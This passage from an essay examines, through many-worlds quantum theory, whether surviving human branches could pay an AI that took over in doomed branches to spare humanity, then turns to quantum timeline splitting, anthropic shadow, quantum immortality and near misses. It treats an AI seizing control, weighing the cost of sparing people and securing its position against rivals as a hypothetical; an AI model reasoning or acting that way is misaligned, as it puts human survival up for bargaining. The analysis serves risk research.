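The AI might lose more than a star by sparing humanity, since doing so could also slow it down. Matolcsi thought the delay would be at most a year, and that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the universe. The table uses that figure and assumes the survivors offer everything they have in exchange.

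| Weight of surviving branches | Stars they could buy in each doomed branch | Delay they could pay for instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 38,000 trillion | 100 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 380 trillion | 1 year |
| 1 in 10 billion | 3.8 trillion | 4 days |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | 1 | less than a millionth of a second |

Survivors with a weight of 1 in 10 billion could easily compensate the AI for the Earth's matter, but not for a year's delay. The commenter habryka thought the AI would need more compensation than even Matolcsi estimated, because leaving humans alive while it secures its position gives them time to build a rival.

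Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that the AI could run simulations too. If survivors have one-thousandth of the weight and run a million simulations in each branch, AIs in the other branches need to run only about 1,000 each to match them. Matolcsi replied that running the simulations takes relatively few resources, but the AI would also have to offer its simulated counterparts a better reward than the survivors do. An AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up several planets to avoid losing one, though some humans would gladly do so to save the Earth.

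Here, people with the same p(doom) should expect different things if an AI takes over in their branch. Anna would still expect 70% of the weight to be in surviving branches, which could easily pay. Ben would conclude that catastrophe was inevitable and that nobody survived to pay. Cleo would expect the survivors to have E[C(1 − C)]/p of the weight, or 0.14/0.3, which is about 47%.

### Survivors from early and late branch points

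Soares's argument is about worlds where humanity comes nowhere near solving alignment. He thought an enormous number of microscopic accidents would have to go the right way for the same people to succeed instead. His best guess was that the branches where they succeeded would have far less weight than 2⁻⁷⁵.

How much less depends on when those branches split from the doomed ones. At one extreme, people can already hear the AI's self-replicating factories approaching. Other versions of them who split off minutes ago and remember the same life are unlikely to rescue them, because almost all of those versions are about to die too.

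Survivors in branches that split from ours earlier have more weight. Soares thought it very likely that 75 well-chosen quantum events 50 years ago could have saved us, because different people would have been born. He was less sure about events within the past few years, since he didn't know when the outcome became hard to change.

With an earlier branch point, though, the survivors may have less in common with us and care about us less. They also have many more doomed populations to help, and can't easily tell which ones existed. A historian in a surviving branch could describe countless civilisations that might have failed, but most of them would have almost no weight in any branch.

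This uncertainty means each rescue takes more resources. If survivors have a weight of one in a billion, or about 2⁻³⁰, and must spread their resources over 2⁵⁰ plausible civilisations for every real one, they can offer each real one only 2⁻⁸⁰, enough for 1/32 of a star. Soares thought this much uncertainty was likely even for a superintelligence, and that there could easily be far more.

Soares later withdrew part of this objection. While he and Matolcsi were working out the terms of a bet, Matolcsi persuaded him that survivors might be able to look for real alien civilisations in their own part of the universe that were about to lose control of an AI, and copy those instead of guessing. This works only if such civilisations exist within reach, but he accepted that the argument could still work.

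### Does safety work imply more survivors?

Matolcsi doubted that survival could have a weight below 2⁻⁷⁵ several years before a takeover. A war over Taiwan might stop chip production, or a president might legalise genetic experiments that produce unusually able researchers. Even ten such accidents in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, would have a combined weight of 10⁻²⁰, almost 400 times 2⁻⁷⁵. So if the weight of survival is below 2⁻⁷⁵, even ten such accidents can't be enough to save humanity. That seems believable for the last day before a takeover, but much less so for the last five years.

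Matolcsi also asked why Soares worked on AI safety if he believed this. Anyone who thinks their work adds some amount to the weight of surviving branches must also think that those branches have at least that much weight. If quantum events over the past 50 years could change the probability of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, then Soares's whole career could change it by no more than that, because a quantum event could have caused his parents to have a different child. In that case, he might do more good by buying malaria bed nets.

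The same reasoning applies over shorter periods. Matolcsi assumed that in any year there is at least a 0.1% chance that someone important to AI safety dies, falls seriously ill or loses their career to a scandal. Lesser illnesses keep people from working for a few weeks. A lucky branch might contain a hundredth of a year more useful work than a typical one. If that hardly changes the weight of survivors, a full year of work can't change it much either. Matolcsi calculated that a year of work could change it by at most about 2⁻⁶², and admitted that the work might still be worthwhile with the whole future at stake. He thought malaria would be the better cause if the weight of survivors were 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

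Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the argument in numbers:

1. Soares is about 35, and a single quantum event 35 years ago could have prevented him from existing.
2. If he had never existed, the probability of an AI takeover would be higher by at least 1 in 10 billion. If the effect were much smaller, he should perhaps be doing something else.
3. So one quantum event 35 years ago could change the risk by at least 1 in 10 billion. Seventy-five such events should be able to change it by more, and 1 in 10 billion is already vastly larger than 2⁻⁷⁵.

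For a branch point ten years ago, Greenblatt imagined that ten quantum events gave Soares one extra week of work, perhaps by changing the weather so that he avoided an illness. If his career lasts 20 years, a week accounts for about a thousandth of the total effect, or 1 in 10 trillion. Multiplying that by 1/1,024 for the ten events still gives more than three million times 2⁻⁷⁵.

Greenblatt thought that survivors in branches that split off 35 years ago might well trade, because many people over 50 would exist in both sets of branches and care about their other selves. But he conceded that a weight of 1 in 10 billion would make trade difficult.

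He also noticed a weakness in his calculation. Soares's work might be very useful or useless, depending on facts about computer science. The 1 in 10 billion averages over both possibilities, but the argument depends on how much the work changes the weight of survivors in the world we actually live in.

Soares's answer relied on this distinction. He agreed that survivors have much more weight than 2⁻⁷⁵ in some of the worlds he considers plausible, and said those worlds motivate his work because his choices can affect the outcome there. His claim was about worlds where Earth is "utterly doomed". He was unsure even about those worlds, but his best guess was that saving us now would take more than 75 quantum events.

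Ben Pace, who said he hadn't followed the whole exchange, suggested that the two sides were confusing the ratio of surviving to doomed branches with their uncertainty about that ratio. Both sides could be right if, for example, Soares is 80% confident that we live in a hopeless world, where survivors have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ whatever he does, and 20% confident that we live in one where his career adds 1 in 2 billion to their weight. His expected contribution is then 1 in 10 billion, as Greenblatt supposed, but in the hopeless world the survivors can offer about one 34-millionth of a star.

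Matolcsi and Greenblatt showed that anyone who thinks safety work is worthwhile should expect the weight of survivors to be far above 2⁻⁷⁵ *on average*. A high average doesn't help people in a doomed branch if nearly all of it comes from worlds that aren't doomed. They can be spared only if survivors have enough weight in their own world. Another commenter also questioned the link with safety work, noting that people can have good reasons to vote even when a single vote won't make a difference.

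### What anyone would do differently

Matolcsi wanted people to commit now to carrying out such rescues if humanity survives. He worried that a million years after the danger had passed, his future self would no longer want to give up planets for people in other branches. Wei Dai replied that nothing we do today can bind our future selves, who might ignore the promise as an adult ignores a childhood vow to spend all their money on comic books. Another participant, Buck, advised people to commit only to thinking about it carefully later.

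The deal also has a drawback that doesn't depend on s. If both sides value planets in proportion to branch weight, every planet the AI gains is one that humans lose. An AI that counts planets will accept only deals in which it gains, so anyone who values planets the same way should refuse. As Matolcsi acknowledged, the trade appeals to people who care especially about saving their friends and children, and who would give up ten distant planets to keep Earth.

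The prospect of trade between branches is a poor guide to what to do today, habryka argued. It makes success more valuable, because survivors can use some of their resources to help other branches, but it does not make failure a better goal. Even people who want to save doomed branches should still try to make their own branch survive. The share of branches that survive would affect how hopeful someone should be after a takeover much more than it would affect their work before one.

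### Splitting the timeline

Other proposals try to change how catastrophes are distributed across branches. In *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (2022), a post on the blog Measure is unceasing, Nuño Sempere suggested using quantum random numbers to make important decisions. If a large funder used a quantum device to decide whether to invest in OpenAI, the two branches might differ enough that one could survive even if the other didn't. Choosing the colour of a house this way would also split the timeline, but both branches would face nearly the same risk of extinction.

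If two branches each have an independent 50% risk of extinction, the probability that at least one survives is 75%. Sempere pointed out that this doesn't increase the total weight of survivors, or anyone's own chance of surviving. He also suggested using quantum randomness widely, for example by having random.org generate its numbers from quantum effects. People have occasionally done something similar, and he recalled that ESPR, a student programme, had admitted some participants by quantum lottery in about 2019.

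A commenter gave an example in which such a split could make a large difference. A government must decide whether to speed up AI research. One policy has a 98% chance of leading to catastrophe and the other is safe, but nobody knows which is which. The government can choose the same policy for every branch or choose by flipping a quantum coin.

| Method | Possible values of C | p(doom) | Varying uncertainty | Shared uncertainty |
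|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy in every branch | 0 or 98%, equally likely | 49% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Quantum coin | 49% | 49% | 0.25 | 0 |

The coin turns almost all the shared uncertainty into varying uncertainty. It guarantees that at least half the branches by weight survive, but it also guarantees that nearly half don't. Anyone who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between the two methods, because p(doom) is 49% either way. (If Albrecht and Phillips are right that quantum events decide ordinary coin tosses, a coin from somebody's pocket would do just as well.)

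Splitting works here because the unknown fact determines which policy is safe. It doesn't help if a shared fact makes both policies fail, such as alignment being too hard for any policy to succeed. Suppose there is a 40% chance that both policies fail, a 40% chance that both succeed, and a 20% chance that only one succeeds, with each equally likely to be that one. Either policy then has a 50% chance of success. Using both in different branches raises the chance that people survive in at least one branch to only 60%, compared with 75% if the policies' outcomes were independent.

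Using quantum randomness to choose between policies can also be harmful. If one policy has a 10% risk and the other 20%, choosing the safer one gives a p(doom) of 10%, while an even quantum split gives 15%. Sempere recognised that adding randomness makes decisions worse on average when people already know which option is best.

A gamble sometimes raises expected value. If preventing a catastrophe takes 500 units of safety research, a plan with a 1% chance of producing 501 is better than one certain to produce 409. But the advantage comes from the chance of reaching 500 units and would be the same if there were only one world.

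### Valuing survival somewhere

A person might have reason to prefer the quantum coin if they think it matters in itself that humanity survives somewhere. In the discussion of Sempere's proposal, one participant compared this to the *Mona Lisa*, since a perfect duplicate would be worth less than the original. Another compared it to a family in danger, where you would want to save as many people as possible but might also care, at least a little, that somebody survives.

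We can represent this attitude by valuing survival at the square root of the surviving weight, so that each additional bit of weight matters less than the last. In the government's case, choosing one policy gives a surviving weight of either 1 or 0.02 and an average value of about 0.57. The quantum coin gives a surviving weight of 0.51 and a value of about 0.71. Someone with this attitude should prefer the coin and would accept a somewhat higher p(doom) to use it.

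*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* discusses a view that might support such values. On this view, running an exact copy of a happy experience on a second computer doesn't increase the amount of happiness, because the number of physical copies is not well defined. Applied to branches, this could mean that one surviving branch is as good as many identical ones. But surviving branches soon contain different people with different lives, so the view wouldn't justify ignoring most of them. Another problem is that if it is especially good for humanity to survive somewhere, it may be especially bad for it to die out somewhere, and the quantum coin makes both certain.

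Having at least one surviving branch is too easy a goal, because some branches almost certainly survive by freak luck already. Sempere later added a note saying he was "no longer as excited" about his proposal and quoting this objection. He also quoted a comment that quantum noise affects how parents' DNA recombines, so branches will come to have different people in them anyway.

A supporter could instead aim for a minimum weight of survivors, such as 1%. The quantum coin might then make a difference, but the supporter would need to explain why 1% matters so much more than 0.9%. If they answer that a world with only freak survivors is hardly better than one with none, they are already treating weight as important, and it is unclear why additional weight should stop mattering above 1%.

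A minimum weight would make practical sense if survivors could help other branches. *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* describes ten identical universes, in each of which a trolley is about to run you over. Button A has a 10% chance of stopping the trolley in all ten, while button B uses a quantum device to stop it in exactly one. Each saves one life on average. But if you are an expert surgeon and travel between universes is possible, the survivor from button B can visit the other nine and revive the other versions of you. If such travel has probability q of being possible, button B saves 1 + 9q lives on average.

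Nothing in many-worlds quantum mechanics suggests that people can travel between branches once decoherence has separated them. Matolcsi's trade wouldn't require travel, because survivors would help by being predictable. If the trade worked, splitting could be useful to someone in Ben's position. He expects a single policy to save every branch or none, which would leave either nobody to rescue or no survivors to make the trade. If he thought that exactly one of two policies would save everyone, choosing between them with a quantum coin would leave survivors in half of the branches by weight. They could trade with the AIs in the other half to spare the people there.

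## What does survival show about the share?

If 2050 passes without an AI catastrophe, people won't be able to tell from their survival alone how much danger they were in. A catastrophe share of 10% leaves survivors in 90% of reruns or branches, and a share of 90% still leaves survivors in 10%.

Survival is still evidence. Suppose someone is equally confident that C, the catastrophe share, is 10% and that it is 90%. The probability of survival is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second, so by Bayes' theorem

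cr(C = 10% | survival) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%.

Surviving only part of the period is much weaker evidence. If the yearly risk stayed constant for 25 years, surviving the first year would raise this person's confidence in the low share from 50% to about 52%. If the danger comes only from AI systems that nobody has built yet, surviving until someone builds them is no evidence about C.

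### When the other outcome leaves no observers

Some people reject this update when the catastrophe is extinction, because nobody would be left to observe it. Anyone who checks in 2051 will find that humanity survived, whether C was 10% or 90%. On this view, observing survival favours neither value, so confidence in the low share should stay at 50%. The objection doesn't apply to a loss of control that humans live to notice.

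In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) raise a similar worry about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. They argue that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of disasters that would destroy all observers. A common comparison is a fishing net with six-inch holes. It catches only big fish, so the catch doesn't show how many small fish are in the pond.

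Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this depends on why the net has big holes. If someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch all its fish, the big holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, the lower the risk, the more likely it is that anyone will be around in 2051. The existence of observers then is therefore evidence of a low risk, even though no observer could find that there were none.

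Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who would still be alive if a disaster had wiped out life on Earth. She can treat Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything Jill knows about its history. The main difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is evidence about how dangerous Earth is.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, frames the question as a choice between two guns in Russian roulette. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger, and survive. You then have to play again, with either the same gun or the other one.

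Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive about once in 1,000, because they always face the dangerous gun once. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun you had, you would have no reason to keep it, so this difference is a good reason to accept the ordinary update. *Against Anthropic Shadow* can defend the opposing view only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history, a choice the paper treats as arbitrary.

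### A digit of π and seven coins

In the many-worlds interpretation, every quantum outcome happens, so some branch will nearly always contain a living person who remembers being you. Believers in quantum immortality conclude that you should always expect to find yourself alive. *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) treats this as a special case of "multiverse immortality", which requires only a very large universe and the view that a copy of you counts as you.

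Miller and Turchin test the idea with a thought experiment. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of π, which you don't know. During the night, a machine tosses seven quantum coins. You wake up if your guess is right or if all seven coins land heads. Otherwise the machine kills you in your sleep.

Your guess has a 10% probability of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. If you wake up, simple Bayesian reasoning says that your guess was probably right:

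0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) = 93.4%.

The AI version concerns a "doomer", someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. She thinks there is a 10% chance that she is mistaken about the danger. If she is right, humanity has a 1 in 128 chance of surviving by luck. So she thinks that C is either 0 or about 99.2%, and her p(doom) is about 89%. If humanity survives, she should be 93.4% confident that she was mistaken, by simple Bayesian reasoning.

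Most people would learn something from waking up, because they had only a 10.7% chance of it. Believers in quantum immortality are already sure they will wake up, so it seems they could do the calculation in advance and go to bed 93.4% confident of a digit they haven't looked up. A doomer who shared their belief could likewise conclude today that AI is probably safe.

Believers can avoid this by following each possibility separately. Their guess is probably wrong, and if it is, they expect the coins to save them. So they should expect, with 90% probability, to owe their survival to the coins.

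| Way of reasoning | Credence before sleeping that the guess is right | Credence after waking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian | 10% | 93.4% |
| Believer who does the calculation in advance | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Believer who follows each possibility separately | 10% | 10% |

Miller and Turchin list three ways out:

1. Give up on estimating these probabilities, or ignore quantum immortality.
2. Accept that quantum immortality lets people predict a digit of π.
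3. Accept a "future anthropic shadow", in which events that will help you survive become more likely now. A war over Taiwan, for example, might slow AI development by cutting off the supply of chips.

They think the third deserves serious consideration because the first two are so unsatisfactory. In a later journal article, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that any doomer who believes in quantum immortality has to reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning.

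They also think the explanation for survival could affect how a doomer invests. If she expects to survive by luck, she might buy shares in a company like Microsoft, because AI would probably have become very powerful in the meantime. If she expects to survive because her view of the danger is mistaken, it may be mistaken because AI progress stalled, which would make the shares a worse investment.

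### Does many-worlds promise survival?

Many supporters of the many-worlds interpretation don't believe in quantum immortality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (O'Brien 2025) names Sean Carroll, David Wallace and the philosopher David Papineau among them. They hold that people in a branching world should be no more confident of surviving than people in a single world governed by chance. On their view, if the branches where you survive have 1/128 of the weight, you should be as worried as if you had a 127 in 128 chance of dying.

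Carroll argues that the branches where you die are as much a part of your future as the others, and that the survivors' good fortune doesn't help the versions of you who die. Papineau says that believers are wrong to apply the certainty a survivor has after the experiment to the time before it. If he is right, nobody is justified in doing the π calculation in advance, which resolves the puzzle.

Papineau says your survival is not evidence for many-worlds, because you learn that *you* are the survivor, which is no more likely on many-worlds than on other theories. O'Brien thinks this position is tenable but has a drawback for anyone who wants a theory containing little more than the quantum state, because it requires some fact about who you are beyond your body and memories. Carroll explicitly rejects any such fact. The same reasoning would also prevent Papineau from using a multiverse to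 explain why the laws of physics happen to permit life.

On what to expect in future, O'Brien argues that the case for using branch weights to guide decisions is incomplete. It explains how a person should weigh the outcomes she cares about, but doesn't show that someone concerned only with her own experiences must care about branches where she has none. According to O'Brien, Wallace doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument on this point.

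To make quantum immortality more appealing, O'Brien imagines a society that depends on a new kind of fusion reactor. The society's best physics implies that the reactors should destroy the world within minutes, yet they have run for over twenty years. O'Brien predicts that people would eventually stop being afraid and expect to keep surviving.

That may be good psychology, but twenty years of survival would be overwhelming evidence that the physics was wrong. This conclusion doesn't follow in the story because the theory there has passed every other test and nobody can find a better one. Doomers have no theory of AI that is as well tested.

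O'Brien's argument also does not change the catastrophe share. He accepts that branch weights are the right guide to what will happen, and disputes only what a person should expect to experience. He limits the argument to instant death without warning, whereas an AI catastrophe might take weeks.

Even if quantum immortality is true, it protects only one person's experiences, not humanity. One commenter on Miller and Turchin's post pointed out that you would probably face an attempt to kill you that keeps failing. The doomer might survive in a branch where nearly everyone else is dead, so her survival would give her no reason to think AI is safe.

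### Luck and being mistaken

The coins illustrate varying uncertainty because they land differently in different branches, like a lucky accident that saves humanity in only some of them. The digit is the same in every branch, so uncertainty about it is shared, like uncertainty about how difficult alignment is. Selecting branches with survivors could favour those where all the coins land heads, but it could not make a wrong guess about the digit right.

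Before you go to sleep, you can infer from many-worlds only that some version of you will wake up. This is certain whether your guess is right or wrong, because the coins all land heads in some branch. It can't be evidence about the digit, so doing the calculation in advance is a mistake.

The weight of the branches where you wake up does depend on the digit. You wake up in every branch if your guess is right, but in branches with only 1/128 of the total weight if it is wrong. So if weight should guide belief, waking up is strong evidence that you guessed correctly.

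We can check this by imagining 12,800 people who each take the test once. About 1,280 guess correctly and wake up. Of the other 11,520, about 90 wake up because of the coins. So about 93.4% of those who wake up guessed correctly, and believers who woke up and still thought they had a 10% chance of being right would lose a lot of money betting at those odds. Likewise, the doomer has no reason to raise her credence that AI is safe before the danger has passed, but she should raise it a great deal afterwards.

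A future anthropic shadow could apply only where survival depends on luck, since no war can change the mathematics of training. But even without a shadow, events that lower the risk would be more common among the branches that survive. Suppose a war over Taiwan happens in 10% of branches by weight, and the catastrophe share is 40% in those branches and 70% in the rest. About 18% of the surviving branches will have had a war. Historians living in them might think that something had favoured the war, but people today should still give it a probability of 10%. Turchin, who wrote most of that part of the post, acknowledges that he hasn't shown how survival in the future could affect what happens now.

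### Near misses

Surviving until 2051 would come too late to help anyone decide what to do about AI. Near misses, meaning incidents that could have led to a catastrophe but didn't, are available sooner. Suppose that each year has a probability P of a serious incident, and that each incident has a probability Q of ending without catastrophe. The probability of a particular history with k incidents in n years and no catastrophe is

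Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

Whatever Q is, the value of P that makes this history most likely is k/n, the observed frequency of incidents.

As Thomas points out, survivors don't need to correct this figure upwards, because two effects cancel out. The first is that survivors see too few catastrophes in their past. In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Survivors will then usually find that eruptions happened in about 1/11 of past periods, which is 5.5 times too few. The second effect is that a long history without extinction suggests that eruptions are rare.

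A commenter on *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes the same point with an example that involves no deaths. You toss a biased coin hundreds of times, and each head might lead you to paint a blue tile red. If the tile is still blue, you have on average had fewer heads than the bias would suggest, but counting heads is still the right way to estimate the bias.

Jack knows Q in Thomas's example, but nobody knows it for AI, and the catastrophe share depends heavily on it. With one serious incident every year for 25 years, the share is about 22% if each incident has a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, and about 93% if each has a 10% chance. Someone who initially considered those two chances equally likely to be correct would, after twenty harmless incidents, be only about 87% confident in the 1% figure.

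A long run of narrow escapes can also suggest that something is protecting us. In the discussion of Miller and Turchin's post, one commenter called such protection an "anthropic angel" and gave the example of engineers who design cars to keep people alive in a crash. Suppose that, before a series of ten AI incidents, you give 5% credence to a safeguard that would prevent catastrophe in all of them, and you think that without it each would have an even chance of ending in catastrophe. After ten escapes, you should be about 98% confident that the safeguard exists.

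But that safeguard might not work on a more capable AI system. The calculations above assume that P and Q stay the same from year to year, which is more plausible for volcanoes than for AI. Near misses can also change the risk, by leading governments to impose stricter controls or by making people complacent. Incidents with a common cause, which the intrusions of 2026 may have had, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

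Repeated small failures provide the most evidence about facts that are the same in every branch, such as whether a training method produces models that break rules. They provide much less evidence about whether people would stop a serious failure in time, which can vary between branches.
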